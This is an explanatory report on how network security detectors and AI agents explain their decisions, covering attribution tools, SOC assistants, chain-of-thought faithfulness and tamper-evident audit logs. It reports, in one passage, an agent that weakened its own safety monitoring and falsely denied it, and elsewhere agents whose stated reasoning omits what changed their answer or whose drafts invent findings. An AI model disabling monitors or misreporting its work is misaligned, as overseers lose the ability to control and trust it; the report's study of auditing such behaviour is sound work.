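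Explanations helped reduce wrong blocks in all three groups of errors. The largest group was 137,583 samples of harmless traffic from infected machines, and the original rules blocked 136,425 of them. Narrower rules, which stopped only the malicious connection requests, blocked none, although the detector still misclassified all 137,583. For the other two groups, the researchers had to change the detector's training, which reduced wrong blocks by 65% and 97%. Those reductions depended on both the explanations and the new training they led to.

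A rule can be no more precise than the attribution it is based on. In the earlier SYN example, two models that agreed on all possible traffic got opposite rankings of TCP and the SYN flags. Blocking a machine's SYN packets stops it from opening new TCP connections, while blocking all its TCP traffic also cuts off existing ones. xNIDS gives more consistent explanations than the other methods that alter inputs at random. When the researchers repeated an explanation, 81% to 91% of its top features stayed the same on average, compared with at most 64% for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. The same flow could still produce different rules on different runs.

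### Controllers that learn from rewards

A firewall rule responds to one detection, but many automatic decisions come in long sequences. A reinforcement-learning controller observes the state of the network, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. By trial and error it learns a policy, which assigns actions to states, that makes the total reward as large as possible:

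$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (This "policy" is a learned behaviour, unlike the written policies that say what a network may do.)

A good action can look bad at first. A controller for streaming video may lower the picture quality now to keep playback from stalling later. An attribution for that action would list the inputs that affected it, such as the download speed, but not the stall it was meant to prevent.

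Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, present Metis, a tool that converts such controllers into decision trees. Like Trustee, Metis trains a tree to imitate the neural network, but it has to allow for consequences. When the tree makes a different choice from the network, it soon reaches states that the network would have avoided. Metis therefore lets the network take over from there, records what it does and adds these examples to the training data. It also samples some states more often than others:

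$$p(s,a)\propto V(s)-\min_{a'}Q(s,a')$$

$V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$, and $Q(s,a')$ is the expected total if the network first takes action $a'$. The difference is large when the worst action would greatly reduce the reward, such as starting a huge download just before the video runs out. The tree's training then gives those decisions the most weight.

Meng and colleagues applied this to Pensieve, which chooses one of six bitrates for every four seconds of video. A tree with 200 leaves lost less than 0.6% of the viewing quality that the network achieved. Its top two layers tested the previous bitrate, which existing hand-written methods didn't do. The researchers rebuilt the network to give that input a more direct effect on the output, and average quality rose by 5.1%.

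They also investigated why Pensieve rarely chose two of the middle bitrates. On a steady connection of 3,000 kbps, it should always have picked 2,850 kbps but did so only 0.4% of the time, switching between 1,850 and 4,300 instead. The tree copied this fault. To fix it, the researchers added more examples of the neglected bitrates to the tree's training data, and the corrected tree beat the original network by about 1% on average. Other researchers had already noticed the neglected bitrates without Metis, so Metis mainly helped here by making the fault easier to repair.

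An operator can also run the tree in place of the neural network. The tree then makes the decisions itself, so its faithfulness to the neural network doesn't need to be checked. In a system that schedules data-centre traffic, the tree performed at most 2% worse and made decisions about 27 times faster.

### Explaining a choice of route

A tree suits a controller that makes one local choice at a time. For a system that plans routes across a whole network, Metis uses a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can each join any number of points. The points are physical links, and each edge is a route that covers several of them. Metis gives every pairing of a route $e$ with a link $v$ a weight $W_{ev}$ between 0 and 1, and looks for the weights that minimise

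$$D(Y_W,Y_I)+\lambda_1\sum_{e,v}W_{ev}+\lambda_2H(W)$$

$D$ measures how much the routing decisions change when the weights suppress parts of the input. The sum keeps the number of important pairings small, and $H$ pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A weight that stays high marks a choice that the routing plan depends on. In one case with two equally long routes, Metis gave a weight of 0.878 to the link where the chosen route turned away from congestion.

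These weights can help an operator who has to move traffic off a route, for example because of its price. Meng and colleagues suggest leaving the route where the weight is lowest, since the original choice mattered least there. In 750 comparisons of two alternatives, this method picked the faster one 72% of the time, and most of the other results were close. This is better than guessing, but an operator should still measure the delay after the change.

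Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Metis can't faithfully convert intrusion detectors with internal memory, and that its interpretations can be wrong. They expect operators to spot the rare errors easily because the interpretations are concise. Image experiments by Adebayo and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since people often failed to reject a defective model unless someone had warned them what to look for.

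### What happens after an action

In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) studied controllers for open radio access networks, where software from different suppliers can control the equipment that connects phones. The controllers divide radio capacity among three services: mobile broadband, large numbers of simple devices, and traffic that can't tolerate delay. For each service, they choose how much capacity to reserve and which of three methods will share it among users.

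Standard explanation methods worked badly for this controller. An autoencoder first compressed 90 measurements into nine numbers, so SHAP could only show which of those nine mattered. SHAP also took 26 hours in experiments with four or more users. Models built from decision trees predicted the controller's actions correctly only 19% to 59% of the time.

EXPLORA records what follows each action and does not analyse the compressed numbers. It draws a graph in which each point is an action, labelled with the bitrates, packet counts and queue lengths measured afterwards, and lines show which action came next. A small decision tree then summarises how the measurements change when the controller alters the capacity, the sharing method, both or neither. Building the graph and the summary took 2.3 seconds on average. For one controller, throughput stayed steady when only the sharing method changed,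 but often dropped when only the capacity changed.

EXPLORA's graph of past actions describes their consequences more than the reasons for them. Fiandrino and colleagues write that the controller uses certain changes "to" reduce throughput, but the graph only shows that throughput fell afterwards. Demand might have fallen at the same time. The graph is still useful for choosing actions. When the controller picks an action with a poor history, EXPLORA can replace it with one that has done better. On an emulator with 42 users and seven base stations, laid out like part of Rome, this raised the median bitrate by 4% and improved the tail of the distribution by 10%.

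Later tools from overlapping teams describe controllers in logical terms. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) turns measurements into statements such as "the number of users rose to the top quarter of its range". Operators can write restrictions in the same form, for example that the controller must not schedule a certain group of users. Replacing actions with better ones from the controller's own history raised the median total reward by 12%.

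*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) adds forecasts and separates the influence of a current measurement from that of its predicted trend, taking about 0.65 milliseconds per decision. It revealed that a video controller used its forecasts with the wrong timing, and a redesigned version achieved a 9% higher average bitrate. SIA can also override actions, which improved the reward for sharing radio capacity by 25% without retraining. But it acts on the first forecast that suggests a better action, without checking the rest. If it has no record of how the controller's own choice performs in the current state, it counts that choice's expected reward as zero, which puts unfamiliar actions at a disadvantage when rewards are normally positive.

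These gains show that a record of past results can improve a controller. But software made the substitutions in most of these cases, so the gains aren't evidence that reading the explanations helped a person understand the controller better.

### Explanations for other software to read

Plans for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, take people further out of the process. According to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), the standards bodies TM Forum and ETSI regard explainability as a precondition for autonomous decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) notes that explanations for fast radio control may have to arrive within 10 milliseconds to one second, which is too fast for an analyst to read and approve them. SIA meets that limit easily, and *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) reports explanations within a few milliseconds on graphics processors. Wei and colleagues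 report that most xNIDS explanations take under 600 milliseconds, which would suit only the slower decisions.

Perin and colleagues propose using attributions as machine-readable records. A detector would send its verdict and the features behind it to the programs that control the network. Those programs could aim a response at the suspicious features, or ask a person when the pattern matches no known threat. They could also treat user-supplied features differently from those the operator controls. Another operator could check the record against its own model before acting on the alert. A lasting change in the attributions might also show that traffic has changed and the detector needs retraining, although Perin and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

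They also raise the main objection, which is that once an explanation triggers actions, attackers have a reason to manipulate it, and methods such as SHAP and LIME aren't built to resist manipulation. An analyst might doubt a misleading explanation, but a program would act on it immediately. Perin and colleagues want attributions to be faithful, resist manipulation and limit what they disclose before any automated policy relies on them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that ordinary attributions for network detectors change substantially under attack, so these requirements are far from being met.

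An attacker may not even need to falsify the explanation, because the sender of a flood of connection requests can forge the source address. If the detector relies on that address, a faithful explanation will include it, and a rule like the one in Wei and colleagues' example will block the address's real owner.

### Why it was blocked, and whether it should have been

Perin and colleagues point out that an attribution identifies what influenced a decision but not whether the decision is reliable enough to act on. They would add an estimate of confidence, which is necessary but not sufficient to justify an action. An explanation such as "the SYN flags raised the score" describes only what caused the model's output. To justify a block, the provider must also show that it was permitted and proportionate, and nothing inside the model can establish that.

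Suppose the bakery's card terminal loses its connection and sends a burst of requests to reconnect. The detector gives the flow a score of 0.90, and SHAP attributes 0.50 of the rise to TCP and 0.30 to the SYN flags. Even if this explanation is perfectly faithful, the provider still has to show three things.

A justification needs a written policy that was in force at the time. The policy might allow automatic measures when an attack is more likely than not, require the least harmful measure available, and end each measure after ten minutes unless a person renews it. The justification also needs an estimate of harm, which depends on how often such flows are attacks. Past cases might show that only 60% of flows with scores near 0.90 were attacks. Finally, it has to compare the alternatives. The figures below are invented, in pounds, and include harm to the bakery as well as to the target of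 an attack.

| Measure | Harm if it is an attack | Harm if it is a false alarm | Expected harm at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Limit the rate of new connections | 150 | 20 | 98 |
| Block the flow | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| Block the bakery's address | 350 | 600 | 450 |

The last column weights the two kinds of harm by their probabilities $p$ and $1-p$:

$$\text{expected harm}=p\,H_{\text{attack}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{false alarm}}$$

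Blocking the address isn't justified, even though it would do less harm than doing nothing (£450 against £600), because blocking the flow would do £300 less harm than blocking the address whatever the probability of an attack. At a probability of 60%, a limit on new connections would be better still, but above about 74%, blocking the flow would be the best choice. The attributions could be the same in both situations, so the provider can't use them to determine which measure is proportionate.

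The explanations do help the network design the measure, because they suggest that it should limit connection requests. The firewall iptables can do this, and Wei and colleagues include such a command in their paper. But the common rule format in xNIDS offers only four actions (drop, allow, modify and whitelist), so xNIDS as designed couldn't choose to limit requests, the least harmful option in this example.

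The bakery could contest such a justification by arguing that a lost Saturday afternoon costs far more than £300, or that the provider counted past alerts as attacks without checking them. Some 6G proposals include part of what is needed to resolve such a dispute. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) proposes networks run by language-model agents, with software that checks authorisation and compliance before and after each action. These checks can show that a rule allowed the block, but somebody still has to defend the rule and the estimates of harm.

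A radio controller's reward already contains some of those judgements. Fiandrino and colleagues trained one controller to favour broadband and another to favour traffic that can't tolerate delay by changing the weights in the reward. They note that giving broadband too much capacity substantially slows the other services. EXPLORA can help an operator see how each controller behaves, but a customer on a slowed service would also want to know who chose the weights and why.

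## Can a language model's explanation of a network decision be trusted?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explain network decisions in two situations. Sometimes a separate detector has made the decision, and the language model only puts the detector's feature attributions into sentences. In other cases the language model works as an agent that looks things up, reaches a verdict or takes an action itself, and then explains why. Readers can compare the first kind of explanation with the attributions it describes. The second kind is harder to check because nobody has a list of the agent's true reasons.

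### What a faithfulness score of 0.99 measures

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026), in *ExAI5G*, present an intrusion detector for 5G networks that comes with written explanations. It works in four steps:

1. A transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use, sorts traffic into harmless traffic and eight kinds of attack, using 29 features.
2. Integrated Gradients gives each feature an attribution.
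3. A surrogate tree, at most four levels deep, imitates the transformer. Its 16 branches become if-then rules.
4. A language model receives the predicted class, the rule that the traffic matched and the five most influential features, and writes three or four bullet points.

The 16 rules have a fidelity of 99.72%, but harmless traffic and two kinds of denial-of-service attack make up 99.7% of the test data. The published precision and recall imply that the transformer assigned only about 760 of the 194,829 test records to the other six kinds of attack. A tree that never predicted any of those six could still have reached a fidelity of about 99.6%. The rules may therefore describe the detector poorly on rare attacks such as SQL injection. A tree of the same depth trained directly on the labelled data had an average F1 of only 0.487 across the nine classes, compared with 0.854 for the transformer.

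Sheikhi and colleagues used three automatic checks to test the explanations that four small language models wrote for 20 records. The similarity check converts the rule and the explanation into lists of numbers and measures how close they are in meaning. All four models scored about 0.67. For actionability, a larger language model rates from 1 to 5 how useful the text would be to a security professional. That model is given only the text, so its rating doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate or invented.

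The faithfulness check looks for words such as "high" where a feature's attribution is positive and "low" where it is negative. The measured scores range from 0.91 to 0.99, short of the "perfect scores" claimed in the paper's introduction. The language models are prompted to use exactly these words, so the check mostly measures how well they follow instructions.

The wording rule also fails to separate a feature's value from its effect. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the score for the predicted class, whether its value was large or small. For one harmless record, three of the language models described a time of 519 seconds as low and the fourth described it as high. In an explanation that the paper presents as high-quality, Phi-4 calls a time of zero "small" and adds that this strongly supports the attack verdict "due to its negative attribution". A negative attribution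 counts against the verdict, so the explanation reverses the feature's effect even though it uses the word that the rule requires, "small".

| Language model | Faithfulness check (0–1) | Actionability, rated by a language model (1–5) | Faithfulness, rated by two experts (1–5) | Actionability, rated by two experts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.99 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
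| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The two security experts gave lower ratings than the automatic rater. They saw the text and the predicted class but not the attributions, so their faithfulness ratings measure how convincing the text seemed.

Even when a language model's explanation repeats the attributions correctly, it can only be as faithful as they are. In the earlier SYN example, two models that make the same decisions as each other on all possible traffic received opposite attribution rankings, and a language model could report both rankings accurately.

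A language model's explanation can also make a detector's shortcut look reasonable. The three most influential features in ExAI5G were the time since the recording began, the time since the connection began, and an identifying number for each connection. Capture software normally assigns these numbers in order, so the number and the time since the recording began mainly show when in the recording the traffic occurred. The detector may have learned when the attacks were running, as the CTU-13 detector had. Sheikhi and colleagues consider the ranking consistent with expert knowledge about timing. Gemma 3 wrote that the connection number 598,269 "suggests a high volume of connections", which sounds sensible for a denial-of-service attack. An expert who saw only the raw feature list might have been suspicious.

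### When the prose contradicts the attributions

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often language models get the direction of an attribution wrong. They took 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, gave five language models the top three SHAP values for each, and checked whether the models' explanations correctly described each feature as helping or hurting the applicant.

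Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%. The two smallest models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o-mini, were right only 76.2% and 71.2% of the time. In 86% of the errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In one dataset, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In a credit-risk case in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), three of the four statements that could be compared with the attributions had the direction reversed, including one that the borrower's income raised the risk.

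Nobody has run this test on network alerts, where the same habit could hide the faults that explanations are meant to reveal. The CTU-13 detector treated port 3389, a common target for attackers, as a sign of harmless traffic. A language model that has learned to associate the port with attacks might describe it as a warning sign that other features outweighed, and the reader would not learn of the fault. Software can catch many such errors before anyone reads the text by comparing the direction stated for each feature with that feature's attribution.

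Language models do much worse when they have no attributions to work from. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues gave two models a description of an intrusion detector, 50 rows of data and the detector's predictions, and asked which features mattered most. On average, GPT-5 named two of the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that can run locally, named one. Both overrated the user agent, the field in which a web browser identifies itself, although SHAP gave it almost no importance. People often associate this field with bots, so rating it highly was a reasonable guess about detectors in general but wrong about this one.

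### Is prose better than a chart?

People generally prefer a language model's explanation to charts alone. Freitas and colleagues showed 38 participants SHAP and LIME charts for a network traffic classifier, along with texts that GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B had written from the same attributions. Three participants chose the charts alone as the most useful explanation, 22 chose GPT-5's text, and 13 chose GPT-OSS-20B's. Six of the 38 had advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and the study didn't test whether anyone had understood the classifier correctly. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that fraud analysts at work also said they could form a first hypothesis faster from a written summary than from a SHAP chart.

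The largest comparison, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), showed 128 people seven explanation charts, with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised participants' sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. But the researchers had told the language model to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies. One text included the finding that heatmaps of the kind shown had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which would probably increase readers' trust even if they understood nothing else.

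An older experiment provides better evidence of understanding. In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the path that a flow took through a small decision tree, which people could in principle read for themselves. They then asked ten evaluators whether the outcome would have changed if a feature had been different. The evaluators averaged 17.3 correct answers out of 25 with GPT-4's text and 12.4 with sentences filled in from a template. The scores varied widely between people, but they measure understanding, which ratings can't. GPT-4 also worked from the tree's actual decision path rather than an approximation of it.

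Understanding a detector better doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict a person's income or a student's result with the help of GPT-4o's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read GPT-4o's reasons for it. The reasons didn't make people more accurate. People who read neutrally worded reasons followed the prediction significantly more often. In further analysis, the researchers found that reliance rose at least as much when the prediction was wrong, a form of over-reliance that satisfaction surveys miss.

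Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that prose explanations of energy forecasts did not improve the accuracy of readers' judgements. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the result needs repeating with human analysts. Given the data, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error figures, they judged the size of its error correctly 41.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% when prose was added. The prose also made them worse at spotting unreliable forecasts.

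### Assistants that investigate alerts

Security teams already use language models for much more than describing detectors. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 uses from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries. The most common topic was what a command does (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). The survey also covers Microsoft's trial of its own Security Copilot, in which 149 novices were 7% more accurate and about 26% faster with the assistant.

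*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* describes an assistant that Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built inside a university SOC and studied in use. Given a ticket, the assistant looks up addresses with reputation services, searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report, alternating between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. In an early test, the team handled eight real tickets both by hand and with the assistant. They report a time saving of about 40%, though the published times total 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the assistant, a saving of 36%. They had built the assistant themselves and already knew each ticket the second time they handled it.

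*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that six analysts at a security operations center used a language model assistant on 108 tickets they chose between April and July 2026. The analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They evidently treated its evidence and its judgement separately.

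The analysts' verdict differed from the assistant's on 36 tickets, in some cases because the assistant lacked local knowledge. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which fires when a device sets up a certain kind of tunnel. Students often set up such tunnels on a university network, but none of the assistant's tools included that information.

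On seven tickets, the assistant called the activity malicious in its draft and the analyst called it harmless. The researchers regard six as judgement calls and one as a clear error. In that case, the alert included a link to a known piece of malware to explain why the rule existed. The assistant looked the malware up and reported it as if it were on the university's computer. The lookup result was accurate but had nothing to do with that computer.

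The researchers also found one invented fact in a draft, a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's output. The address fitted the pattern that the alert described and looked like any other finding. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts hardly used the assistant at first because its reports described lookup results in words, so the analysts had to repeat the lookups to be sure. The researchers then made the software save a screenshot of each page it consulted. The assistant's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, though the researchers also improved the report layout during that time. A text-only language model can't produce a reputation service's page the way it can invent a sentence about the service. Across all 108 tickets, analysts asked for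 raw evidence six times and for an explanation once.

These figures don't measure accuracy. The analysts had read the assistant's reasoning before they decided, and nobody investigated the same tickets independently.

### Does the stated reasoning match what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could leave out what determined the answer, even though it may read like a record of the decision. Researchers test this by changing something and checking whether the answer and the reasoning change together.

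One common design uses hints. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and honest reasoning should mention it:

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

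If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint for 30 of them, the rate is 30%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation that used six types of hint on questions from two standard exams for language models. It notes that previous studies each covered at most four models, and it extends the test to a wide range of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

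In another type of experiment, researchers keep the question the same but cut the model's reasoning short or insert a mistake into it, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the altered part. *Lie to Me* notes that when an earlier team did this with Claude models, how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes individual concepts in a question to see which ones affect the answer, then compares them with those named in the explanation. It tests three language models on two sets of questions and finds explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Two studies from 2026 suggest that no single rate can describe how faithful a model's explanations are. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that faithfulness depends on where and how a cue about the preferred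 answer reaches the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's written reasoning can diverge from the answer that follows. A SOC that reads only the final report could miss something mentioned in that reasoning.

A model may carry out every step of reasoning it writes down but leave out something else that influenced its decision. In an investigation, the missing influence could be the one that matters, such as the alarming name of the rule that raised the alert.

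A ticket from the early SOC test shows why it is hard to know whether a language model's explanation can be trusted. The alert suggested an SQL injection, and the assistant called it malicious, citing the matching rule and the sender's bad reputation. The analyst told it to check the traffic. It found an ordinary request for an image with "Reverse" in its file name and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. The traffic may have changed the verdict, as the assistant wrote in its new report. But the analyst's request also hinted that the first answer was wrong, and the model might have responded to that hint while citing the traffic as its reason. To find out which changed the verdict, someone would have to rerun the ticket with the traffic included from the start and no sign of doubt from the analyst.

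The hint experiments use exam questions, so their rates may not carry over to security work. The latest of these studies dates from August 2026 and doesn't cover models released since. The SOC assistant mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model chosen because it fitted on the SOC's own hardware. Of the language models in the studies above, GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest to current, but Truss and colleagues used it only to describe charts. A stronger model might make fewer factual errors, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with SHAP values, but that wouldn't show that it reports its own reasons more faithfully.

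### What an agent's account can serve as

An agent's account can help guide an investigation because it lists what the agent apparently looked up, offers an interpretation and gives the analyst something specific to check. It is not evidence that the events it describes took place. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring").

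| Claim in the agent's report | What can confirm it |
|---|---|
| "The reputation service flagged this address." | The service's response, saved by the tool and not retyped by the model |
| "This computer contacted that address." | Connection logs or recorded packets |
| "The request was for an image." | The recorded request |
| "The malware is on this computer." | Evidence from the computer itself, since a genuine lookup of the malware isn't enough |
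| "I blocked only this flow." or "I changed nothing." | The firewall's own record of changes, kept where the agent can't edit it |
| "I closed the alert because the request was harmless." | Repeated runs with the request changed and everything else kept the same |

The first five claims concern events outside the language model, so logs can settle them. If the bakery's provider used such an agent, its firewall records could prove that the agent blocked the card payments and when. The last claim is about what caused a verdict, which no log records. A log can show that the agent retrieved the request before it closed the alert, which is consistent with the stated reason but doesn't prove it. Rerunning the model with and without the request would be stronger evidence, if the provider has kept the same version of the model and all of its input. But a language model can give different answers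 to the same input, so even those runs would show only how much the request usually affects the verdict.

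## What record does an auditor need beyond an explanation?

Suppose the bakery complains in December 2026 that its internet provider blocked its card payments for an afternoon in June. The provider replies with a SHAP explanation, which attributes 0.50 of the flow's score to TCP and 0.30 to the SYN flags. An auditor can't tell from these numbers whether the model gave the flow that score, whether the score was above the threshold, or who decided to keep the block all afternoon. The provider may also have retrained the model since June, so testing the current version might not reproduce the original score.

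To reconstruct the decision, the auditor needs details that the provider saved at the time. The following example record of the block uses invented values.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 June 2026, 14:02:11 | When did the block start? |
| Input | The flow's packets and their hash | What traffic did the provider judge? |
| Features | 78 values; extraction code, version 3.2 | Did the software turn the packets into the right numbers? |
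| Model | Version 5.1; hash of the model file | Which model gave the score? |
| Score and threshold | 0.90; 0.80 | Why did the flow count as an attack? |
| Policy | Version 12: block for ten minutes; a person must approve each renewal | Did the provider's rules allow the block? |
| Action | Blocked the card terminal's connections to the payment service; renewed 23 times; ended at 18:02:11 | What did the network do, and for how long? |
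| Human intervention | None | Did anybody check the decision? |
| Explanation | SHAP values, software version, background flows | Can somebody else compute the same explanation? |

The auditor can repeat the decision with the stored packets and the same software versions. If the score is again 0.90, the provider's account of the score is correct. The record also shows that nobody approved any of the 23 renewals, although the policy required a person to approve each one. No explanation of the score could show this fault.

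An auditor also needs the version of the code that extracted the features, which is easy to overlook. Cloudflare's outage and many of the errors in CIC-IDS-2017 arose while software was preparing the features. An auditor who started from the stored feature values would repeat such an error without noticing it.

A provider might save space by keeping only the hash of the packets. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that a copy is genuine but couldn't recreate the packets from it, so somebody would still need to have kept a copy. Packets that the payment company recorded at its own end wouldn't match the hash, because every router on the way changes their TTL.

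The auditor and the provider also have to agree on what claim the records will be used to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes fixing four things before examining the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We follow our blocking policy" specifies none of these. A provider could instead claim that a person approved every renewal in June 2026, as version 12 of the policy requires, and agree that the auditor will check this by comparing the firewall's log with the log of approvals.

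One unapproved renewal contradicts this claim, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the logs include every renewal and an approval for each one. If the provider has lost the approval log for that afternoon, Zhao would call the claim undecidable and report the loss as a separate fault. These rules come from an invented case about an AI agent that sends emails, and nobody has yet tested them in real audits.

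General logging requirements may not produce the records an auditor needs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically but, as Zhao points out, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A draft internet standard for AI agents requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. The equivalent in a network log would be recording "blocked" without the address or the duration.

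### How a tamper-evident log works

The provider keeps the record, so it could lower the threshold or add an approval after the bakery complains. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. A typical design works as follows:

1. The software writes each record in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
2. It computes a new hash from the record and the previous record's hash. The first record uses a fixed starting value.
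3. It signs the record with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, which stores it with the time.
5. The auditor later recomputes all the hashes, checks the signatures, and compares the results with the outside party's copies.

In symbols, the hash of record $r_i$ is

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\parallel r_i)$$

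where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean that the software joins the two pieces of data. If the provider changes the threshold in record 500, that record no longer matches its stored hash. The checking program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the position of the first mismatch.

The hash chain isn't enough without the outside party, because the provider has both the software and the key. The provider could change record 500, recompute every later hash and sign the records again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), on a system for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a complete rewrite. Removing the newest records is even easier. The chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, still passes its check if somebody deletes the newest records or empties the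 log.

Tamper-evident logging takes little processing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured an overhead of tens of microseconds per event, and the check caught every alteration in 2,000 trials. At 50 microseconds each, logging 10,000 new flows a second would take half of one processor's time.

A valid log proves that its records haven't changed since the outside party received the hash, but not that they are true or that none are missing. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal that adds trusted timestamps to such logs, says an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That holds for records that entered the log before a timestamp, but not for events the operator never logged. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the records an AI agent's software kept about itself. The software's own hash chain flagged none, while a log outside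 that software flagged all 28.

The provider therefore needs a second log that the detector can't write to, such as the firewall's. The payment company's records might also show when the terminal's connections stopped.

A genuine record can also contain a false explanation. If the provider computed the SHAP values from a different model and stored them on 6 June, the log would still pass every check in December, but it would prove only that the provider stored that explanation in June.

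### When the audited company supplies the explanation

The provider may owe the bakery compensation, so it has a reason to prefer some explanations to others. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial contexts like this one from cooperative ones, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial context, a company expects people to use its explanation against it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the company usually doesn't need to falsify the explanation, because it can choose among many defensible ones.

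The company can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model, and the reference data. On a standard credit-risk dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. On another dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a case on which they agreed.

In the earlier SYN example, changing only the reference data could change what the provider tells the bakery. The provider calculated its attributions by comparing the bakery's flow with a UDP flow. If the comparison is instead with a TCP flow without SYN flags, which scores 0.40, the attribution is zero for TCP and 0.50 for the SYN flags. Both calculations are correct, but a provider that wanted to blame the bakery's card terminal would compare the bakery's flow with other TCP traffic.

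Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. Even an examiner with all the code and training data couldn't establish which explanation is correct, because no single correct explanation exists.

An auditor can still reasonably use the provider's explanation as a hint about what to test. In experiments for *XAudit* (2022), explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries that an audit needed, although the theoretical worst cases remained discouraging. The study leaves incorrect explanations, the main worry here, to future work.

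The audit can have the same conflict of interest. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests that "evaluation" may be a better word than "audit" when a product team examines its own system.

### What can a customer check from outside?

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a customer who receives one explanation from a remote service can't verify it. The paper compares the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for an illegal reason but tells them a harmless one, such as their white shoes. The person turned away can confirm that their shoes are white and that they can't get in, but not that the shoes are the reason.

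A company can automate this trick. It makes a decision about a customer with its real model, builds a substitute that reaches the same decision without using the feature it wants to hide, and then explains the substitute. A suitable substitute always exists, because a model could reject that customer and accept everyone else. For yes-or-no decisions, half of all possible models that avoid the hidden feature would work.

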